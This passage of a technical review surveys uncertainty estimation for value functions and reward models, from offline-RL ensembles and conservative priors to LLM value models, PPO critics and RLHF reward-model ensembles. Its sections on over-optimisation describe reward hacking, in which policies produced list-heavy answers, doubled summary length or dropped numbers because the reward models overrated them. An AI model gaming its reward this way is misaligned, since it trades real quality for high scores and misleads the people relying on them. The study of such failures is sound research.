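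These results support using measures based on distance or density to detect a broken sensor. They are weaker evidence about offline learning, where a policy can exploit errors at actions close to the recorded ones. The value of a familiar state can also be uncertain. In Zanger and colleagues' task-rejection test, an agent that relied on the familiarity of its starting position did worse than one that rejected tasks at random.

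### Does disagreement measure a lack of data?

Some researchers doubt that disagreement between large networks measures missing data at all. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) found that an ensemble's diversity contributed little to its uncertainty estimates on unfamiliar data. Diversity instead correlated strongly with how much a single larger network improved on the ensemble's members.

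Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, explain this with a simple model. Each member has D fixed random features, and training fits only the output weights. They prove that if D is larger than the number of records n, the average of infinitely many members is the same as one infinitely wide network. The variance among members is therefore the average squared difference between a member and that network. It measures how much a member's predictions would change if it had more features.

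If the features are normally distributed, this variance also has a Bayesian meaning:

variance = r² · |h|² / (D − n − 1)

Here r² is the posterior variance of a Gaussian process, and |h| measures the size of the function that the infinitely wide network learns. The spread then ranks inputs correctly, but its scale depends on the width of the networks. With 6 records and 200 features, the divisor is 193. Doubling the features to 400 raises the divisor to 393 and lowers the spread by 30%, even though the data are the same. With ReLU features, which are closer to those of real networks, Dern and colleagues found that the variance also differed in shape from that of the Gaussian process.

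The results also differ in how the spread depends on the scale of the rewards. In this model |h| is proportional to the labels, so multiplying every label by 100 would multiply the spread by 100, but in Zanger and colleagues' theorem the spread would not change. Dern's ensemble members start with output weights of zero and differ only in their features, while Zanger's differ in their starting functions. So even in theory, what the spread measures depends on which part of the network is random.

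It is unclear how far the argument applies to critics of the usual size. A Q-network for the hopper has fewer weights than a "medium" dataset has transitions, so by a simple count it is not overparameterised. But many of the transitions are nearly identical, so the data may leave many directions in feature space uncovered.

*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) gives a related reason to expect less disagreement in larger models. If each member is itself an average of many networks, the disagreement between members shrinks toward zero as more networks go into each average. Averages of 100 independent networks have a tenth of the spread of single networks. A very wide network may behave like such an average. This would fit Ghasemipour and colleagues' finding that the spread almost vanished in very wide networks under one weight scaling.

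Young shows that disagreement between ensemble members can almost vanish even when the uncertainty is real. A hidden bit sets the probability that a label in one region is 1 to either 10% or 90%, and all the data come from another region, where the labels reveal nothing about the bit. The best single prediction is 50%, so training drove all eight members towards it. Their disagreement fell from 0.231 to 0.00035, while the true uncertainty stayed at 0.368.

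More data from the same region would not help, but a few labels from the other region would. Likewise, more recordings of the same behaviour policy may provide no information about an action it never takes. The collapse result assumes that training has a single best solution, as when a network learns from many related tasks. An ordinary offline critic, trained once on one dataset, is closer to the linear case, where the starting weights determine the spread.

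Other researchers defend ensembles. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) compares an ensemble's disagreement with a separate estimate of the uncertainty due to randomness in training. The two were similar in size and had a correlation of about 0.95. Randomness in training also contributed more uncertainty than the choice of data sample did. Disagreement therefore measures a real source of error, but it cannot reflect an error that every training run makes. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) calls that part of the uncertainty "invisible" to ensembles.

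*Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (2025) defends the Bayesian interpretation. It argues that an ensemble averages exactly over the posterior in empirical Bayes, where the prior is also learned from the data. This does not determine how large the spread should be for unfamiliar actions. If many networks fit the data equally well, any distribution over them is an equally good prior in empirical Bayes, including one that includes only networks that agree about an action the data do not cover.

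### An explicit belief about unsupported actions

*Conservative Value Priors* (Valdettaro, Li and Faisal, 2026) uses a prior with a low mean μ, which assumes that a policy performs poorly unless the data show otherwise. The agent maximises the posterior mean instead of a lower confidence bound. An action without data keeps a value near μ, so the agent avoids it without needing a spread.

They call an action supported if the data are sufficient to infer its value under the current policy. Even a recorded action can be unsupported. Suppose action a earns 5 and leads to a state where the policy picks an unrecorded action b. With γ = 0.9, the data show only that Q(a) = 5 + 0.9 × Q(b). If both values have a prior mean of 0 and equal variances, and there is almost no noise, the posterior means are 2.8 for a and −2.5 for b. With a prior mean of −20, they are −16.1 and −23.5. An agent choosing between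 a and an action known to be worth 2 would take a under the first prior and the other action under the second.

Valdettaro and colleagues prove that, in deterministic environments with finitely many states and actions, a prior with a low enough mean μ and a large enough variance ranks every supported action above every unsupported one. In practice, they suggest subtracting the smallest recorded reward from all rewards and setting μ to 0. By this reasoning, DRVF's prior mean is too high on antmaze.

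The neural version adds one term to the usual TD loss:

loss = TD loss + λ · average of (Q(s, a_π) − μ)²

where a_π is an action from the current policy. CQL also lowers the values of the policy's actions, but this term pulls them towards a chosen level. Applied to SAC without a large ensemble, it gave an average score of 76.9 over 15 locomotion datasets, compared with 67.3 for CQL. On the nine medium, medium-replay and medium-expert datasets the average was 85.6, below EDAC's 93.4. The score on medium hopper data was 72.2, with a standard deviation of 20 over five runs. Valdettaro and colleagues tuned λ for each task by testing policies in the simulator. On medium halfcheetah data, weakening the prior generally improved the score until training became unstable.

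The neural version estimates only the posterior mean, so it can't give a bound with a stated probability. For small datasets, an exact version based on Gaussian processes also gives a standard deviation. Valdettaro and colleagues tested it with four expert runs of a task in which a car must build up speed to climb a hill. The standard deviation was small near the recorded states and large elsewhere. The value estimates stayed low in unfamiliar states, including some from which the learned policy reached the goal.

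## What changes when the value function is a large language model?

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning terms, the state is the question plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. The reward often comes only at the end, for example 1 for a correct answer to a maths problem and 0 for a wrong one. A value model estimates the expected final reward of a partial solution. A search program can use this estimate to choose which partial solutions to continue, and a training algorithm can use the value model as a critic. A reward model scores finished answers, usually by predicting which of two answers people would prefer. Both kinds of model are normally language models whose last layer outputs one number instead of the next token.

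### Fixed labels instead of TD targets

Most language-model value functions are not trained on their own estimates. To train a value model for maths, programmers sample complete solutions, check the final answers and label every partial solution by whether the final answer was right. Some instead use the success rate over several continuations sampled from each partial solution, as *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) describes. Reward models learn from people's choices between pairs of answers.

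Each of these labels already reflects what happened later in the solution, so uncertainty does not have to be propagated through TD targets. There is no need to choose between shared and independent targets, and a Bayesian last layer no longer misses errors from bootstrapped targets. But the labels depend on the policy that wrote the solutions, so they go out of date as training changes that policy.

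A critic can work either way. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm for training language models, judges each token by its advantage, which is a sum of TD errors:

A_t = δ_t + γλδ_{t+1} + (γλ)²δ_{t+2} + …, with δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

If γ and λ are both 1, the later value estimates cancel because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The sum reduces to the total remaining reward minus V(s_t), and the critic can train on plain returns. If λ is below 1, the later estimates stay in the sum.

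Robot control still relies on TD targets. *Optimal Transport Q-Learning for Flow Policy Steering and Acceleration* (2026) trains ten critics on one pessimistic target, so their disagreement about a later state lowers the value estimates of earlier states. With the coefficient of 0.5 used on most tasks, the published formula subtracts a penalty of only 0.16 standard deviations.

Language models also make it easier to test a value bound. A tester can sample 100 continuations of a partial solution and count the correct answers, which estimates the true value with a standard error of at most 0.05. No such automatic check exists for human preferences.

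### What the members share

A language model with seven billion weights has about 100 times as many weights as SAC-N's 500 critics combined. The members of a language model ensemble therefore usually share one pretrained body, in one of two ways.

One way to build the ensemble is to put several small heads on the language model's last hidden layer. All members then share a single forward pass through the model, but every head receives the same features, as in a multi-head Q-network.

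The other is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each large weight matrix and adds the product of two narrow ones. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, an adapter of rank 16 needs 131,000 weights instead of 16.8 million. Each member has its own adapters, so it computes its own features. This saves memory but little running time, because the whole model must run once per member. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites an earlier comparison in which LoRA ensembles of reward models were harder for the policy to exploit than linear heads.

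An early test of small ensembles on a language model did not settle which size works best. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models via Epistemic Neural Networks*, Osband, Asghari and colleagues (2023) used uncertainty to choose which examples to label while fine-tuning BERT, a model with about 100 million weights, on language-understanding tasks. They compared ensembles of 1, 3, 10 and 30 heads, and ten worked best. But each training step drew only ten heads at random, with repeats, so a given head took part in 65% of the steps in the ensemble of ten and 29% in the ensemble of 30. The larger ensemble may therefore have done worse because its heads had too little training. An epinet matched ordinary training with half the labels, and it used less computation than the ensemble.

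### A value model that guides search

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Search and Value Models*, added uncertainty to a value model based on Mistral 7B. The task was GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The search writes eight candidate next steps for every solution it will keep, scores all the candidates and discards the rest. The table shows how often at least one finished solution was correct. (The paper calls this "coverage", but it has nothing to do with the coverage of an interval.)

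| Finished solutions | Independent sampling, no search | Ordinary value model | Value model with uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.9% | 75.4% | 67.8% |
| 8 | 84.7% | 84.0% | 87.5% |
| 16 | 90.8% | 85.8% | 90.5% |

With 16 solutions, using uncertainty prevented most of the damage that the ordinary value model did, but the search still performed no better than independent sampling, which generates roughly an eighth as much text. With one solution, using uncertainty made the search worse.

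The head follows Ensemble++, a method similar to a linear epinet. It adds a random combination of ten components to the mean estimate m. Each component is the sum of a fixed random part and a trainable part. The head adds about 86,000 parameters to the language model's seven billion.

The spread ignores the labels, like that of a Bayesian last layer. During training, the program adds each component's output c to the mean and also subtracts it, and compares both results with the same label y. The average loss is

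½[(m + c − y)² + (m − c − y)²] = (m − y)² + c²

The label does not appear in the term that contains c, so each component learns to output zero on the recorded features. Two partial solutions with equally common features therefore get the same spread, even if one led to correct answers every time and the other only half the time. The second value is harder to estimate from a few samples. The fixed random part receives only the body's features, so the spread cannot reveal feature collapse.

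Yu and colleagues choose candidates by Thompson sampling, repeating the draw until they have enough different candidates. They also tried ranking candidates by an upper confidence bound, the mean plus one standard deviation, estimated from 100,000 samples. This did worse than the ordinary value model, and sampling noise cannot explain the failure with so many samples.

Part of the benefit of Thompson sampling may come from randomness alone, which makes the kept solutions more varied. Ranking candidates by their estimated probability of being the best did worse than sampling in proportion to that probability. Adding the same amount of random noise to every candidate's ordinary value would be a useful control. Using uncertainty helped little on MATH, a harder set of problems. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the value model's poor accuracy.

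### Two small critics for a large policy

In ordinary PPO the critic is as large as the policy. Many researchers have therefore switched to GRPO, which has no critic and compares each answer's reward with the average for other answers to the same question. *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization* (Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) kept the critic but made it much smaller. Two critics with 1.7 billion weights each could guide a policy with 14 billion, although one alone could not. Peak memory was 20% lower than with ordinary PPO, and each training step was about 20 seconds faster. With two critics of four billion weights each, the policy scored about 3 points higher than with GRPO on maths benchmarks.

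Liu and colleagues found that adding a second critic barely helped at first. Both critics started from the same pretrained model with different heads and trained on the same data, so they gave almost identical values. In robot control, ensemble members differ because they start from random weights, but these two critics started with nearly all the same weights. Giving each critic a different half of the sampled answers to every question solved this by making the gap between their estimates much larger.

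Splitting the data between critics adds disagreement caused by chance differences in the rewards. Critics that train on the same labels all fit the same noise, so their spread doesn't include it. For example, if each of two critics averages its half of n independent rewards with standard deviation ν, its estimate has a standard error of ν√(2/n). The mean of the two estimates has a standard error of ν/√n, so the spread between the critics overstates the error of their mean by a factor of 1.4. The spread still omits errors that both critics inherit from the pretrained model.

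Using more than two critics gave no comparable gain, and averaging their estimates worked better than taking the minimum, unlike in SAC-N. PPO keeps collecting answers from the current policy, so it can correct an overestimate that an offline agent could not.

The algorithm uses disagreement between the critics without computing a confidence bound. It skips the policy update at the 20% of token positions where the critics agree most, on the grounds that little is left to learn there. In a test that reused each sample four times, this improved the score by about 6 points. PPO can also give the policy a bonus for varied behaviour. Withholding this bonus at the 20% of positions where the critics disagree most gained about 7 points.

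Two critics give only a noisy ranking of positions by uncertainty. Suppose the true spread is 1 at half the positions and 3 at the others, and the critics' errors are normal and independent. About a quarter of the positions with the smallest gaps between critics will then come from the uncertain half. Such mistakes may average out over the thousands of tokens in a policy update, but not in a lower bound on a single answer. Liu and colleagues evaluated the critics by the policy's accuracy and did not compare the critics' values with actual success rates.

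### Reward models under heavy optimisation

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a policy to write answers that a reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting from the starting policy. A simpler method, best-of-n, samples n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Both favour answers that the reward model overrates, just as an offline agent favours actions whose value it overestimates. Researchers call this over-optimisation or reward hacking.

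Reward models need a correction before anyone can measure their spread. They usually follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which only the difference between two scores matters:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

If one ensemble member scores two answers 5 and 3, and another scores them −5 and −7, both predict the same preference, but the standard deviation of their scores for each answer is 7.1. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) prevent this by adding a small penalty on the squared sum of the two answers' scores, which centres them near zero.

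They then tested whether ensemble members can safely share a pretraining run. They pretrained the language model T5 five times from different random seeds, at each of three sizes, and fine-tuned each copy five times on preference data. From the 25 reward models at each size, they built ensembles of five whose members either shared one pretraining run or each came from a different one.

On held-out preference data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. At the largest size, three billion weights, accuracy in judging summaries was 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8. But when two of these models each chose the best of 64 summaries, they picked the same one 43% of the time if they shared a pretraining run and 26% if they did not. On average, a model scored its own choice at 2.88, while other models from the same pretraining run scored it at 2.63 and models from other runs at 2.35. Comparing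 models that shared pretraining therefore exposed less than half as much overestimation as comparing models pretrained separately.

Ensembles with separate pretraining also chose better summaries. As scored by a larger reward model, the best of 64 summaries beat an ordinary one 85.3% of the time when chosen by a single reward model, 87.3% when chosen by the mean of five members with shared pretraining, and 90.0% when the five had separate pretraining. With separate pretraining, subtracting one standard deviation from the mean gave 89.5%, and taking the minimum gave 88.3%. So the improvement came from averaging out errors, not from pessimism, although pessimistic scores did slightly better with the smallest models.

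RLHF is a harder test because the policy can move much further from its starting point. The table shows the judge's average score for summaries from policies trained on a single reward model or on the mean of five. With a smaller drift penalty, the policy is optimised more heavily against the reward.

| Size of each reward model | Drift penalty | Single model | Five, shared pretraining | Five, separate pretraining |
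|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 0.1 | −0.40 | −0.39 | −0.37 |
| 220 million | 0.01 | −1.78 | −1.31 | −0.82 |
| 770 million | 0.03 | 1.51 | 1.66 | 1.85 |
| 770 million | 0.01 | 1.43 | 1.56 | 2.04 |

With the larger reward models, only the ensemble of separately pretrained models still improved quality under the heaviest optimisation. With the smallest ones, heavy optimisation lowered quality for every type of ensemble. The judge used to measure quality was trained on the same preference data as the reward models, so it may share some of their errors. Measured over-optimisation was greater when the judge was a different language model that had not been trained on those data.

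Ensemble members shared some errors even when they were pretrained separately. After the policy was trained to be a helpful assistant, about 50% of its answers were in list format, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length when the policy was trained for quality, and left out numbers when it was trained for factual accuracy. All five members scored these changes higher, so penalizing disagreement among them could not have prevented the changes.

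*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that averaging unbiased reward models reduces over-optimisation, but notes that members built from one base model may have correlated errors, which averaging cannot remove. Suppose each member's error has a standard deviation of 1, and any two members' errors have a correlation of 0.8. The error of the ensemble mean then has a standard deviation of 0.92 with five members and 0.89 with 500. The spread between members is about 0.45 in both cases, half the actual error.

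Pretraining gives reward models specific preferences as well as random errors. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found systematic differences in values between reward models built on Llama and on Gemma, two families of open models. The differences remained in new reward models trained on the same preference data. The members of an ensemble built only on Llama would therefore share Llama's biases. Mixing families could expose some of these biases, but families trained on similar text may still share errors.

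### Bayesian heads on reward models

A Bayesian last layer on a reward model needs only one body, but its posterior does not by itself make a policy cautious. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) shows this for RLHF's usual objective. If the drift penalty has weight c, the best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/c). Averaging this factor over a normal distribution of rewards with mean m and standard deviation s has the same effect as replacing the reward with

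m + s²/2c

With c = 0.1 and s = 0.5, uncertainty adds 1.25 to the score. A designer who wants the policy to avoid uncertain answers must use a lower bound or another penalty.

*RewardUQ* (2026) compared a Bayesian linear head, an ensemble of 20 small network heads, an ensemble of eight LoRA adapters, and dropout with 20 samples. The reward models had 0.6 to 32 billion weights, though the LoRA and dropout versions stopped at four billion because of the compute they needed. No method was best throughout, and the choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. The Bayesian head and the 20 heads did well on a starting model already trained on 26 million preference pairs, but did worse than LoRA and dropout on a general-purpose one. Both head-based methods keep the starting model's features fixed, so they can't make up for features that miss what people care about.

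For the two models examined most closely, with 0.6 and 4 billion weights, all four methods had a calibration error below 0.1 for predicted preferences and below 0.01 for the bounds. The calibration error for the bounds is a weak test, because a lower bound of 0% for every comparison would score perfectly. Comparisons are grouped by their lower bound, and a group adds to the error only if the preference was less frequent in it than its average bound. On the general-purpose model with 32 billion weights, the bounds from the 20 heads were much worse.

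The Bayesian head's bounds also differ from the intervals its posterior implies. A Laplace approximation for the Bradley–Terry model weights each comparison by p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of the preference, so no weight exceeds 0.25. *RewardUQ* gives every comparison a weight of 1 to save computation, which makes the spread at most half as large in directions with plenty of data. It then multiplies that spread by only 0.5 to set the bounds.

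Another choice widens the bounds on a preference. The method combines the lowest plausible score of one answer with the highest plausible score of the other, as if their errors always had opposite signs. But two answers to the same question share much of their uncertainty, so each score might have a spread of 1 while the difference between them has a spread of 0.1. Low measured errors can therefore result from faults that offset each other. *RewardUQ* did not train policies on these scores, so it does not show whether the bounds stay reliable under heavy optimisation.

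RLHF depends on whether an answer scores above or below the average for its question, and a bound can address that directly. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calculates the smallest change to the reward model's last-layer weights that would move an answer to the other side of the average. If an answer scores 0.5 above average and its features lie a distance of 10 from the average features, a change of length 0.05 is enough. A last-layer Laplace approximation would give the probability that the model has put the answer on the wrong side. Unlike the smallest change, which treats all directions alike, this probability accounts for which directions the preference data cover.

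Laplace approximations can also cover LoRA adapters, which accounts for some of the uncertainty about the features. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) cites earlier work that used this method to reduce over-optimisation in best-of-n selection.

The largest reported gain from reward uncertainty comes from choosing which comparisons people should label. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) combined an epistemic neural network with Gemma language models and chose informative comparisons. With fewer than 20,000 labels, their algorithm matched ordinary offline RLHF with 200,000. This tenfold reduction in labels is not due to the uncertainty estimates alone, because the algorithm also updated both the reward model and the policy as new labels arrived, and added a small positive amount to every reward signal.
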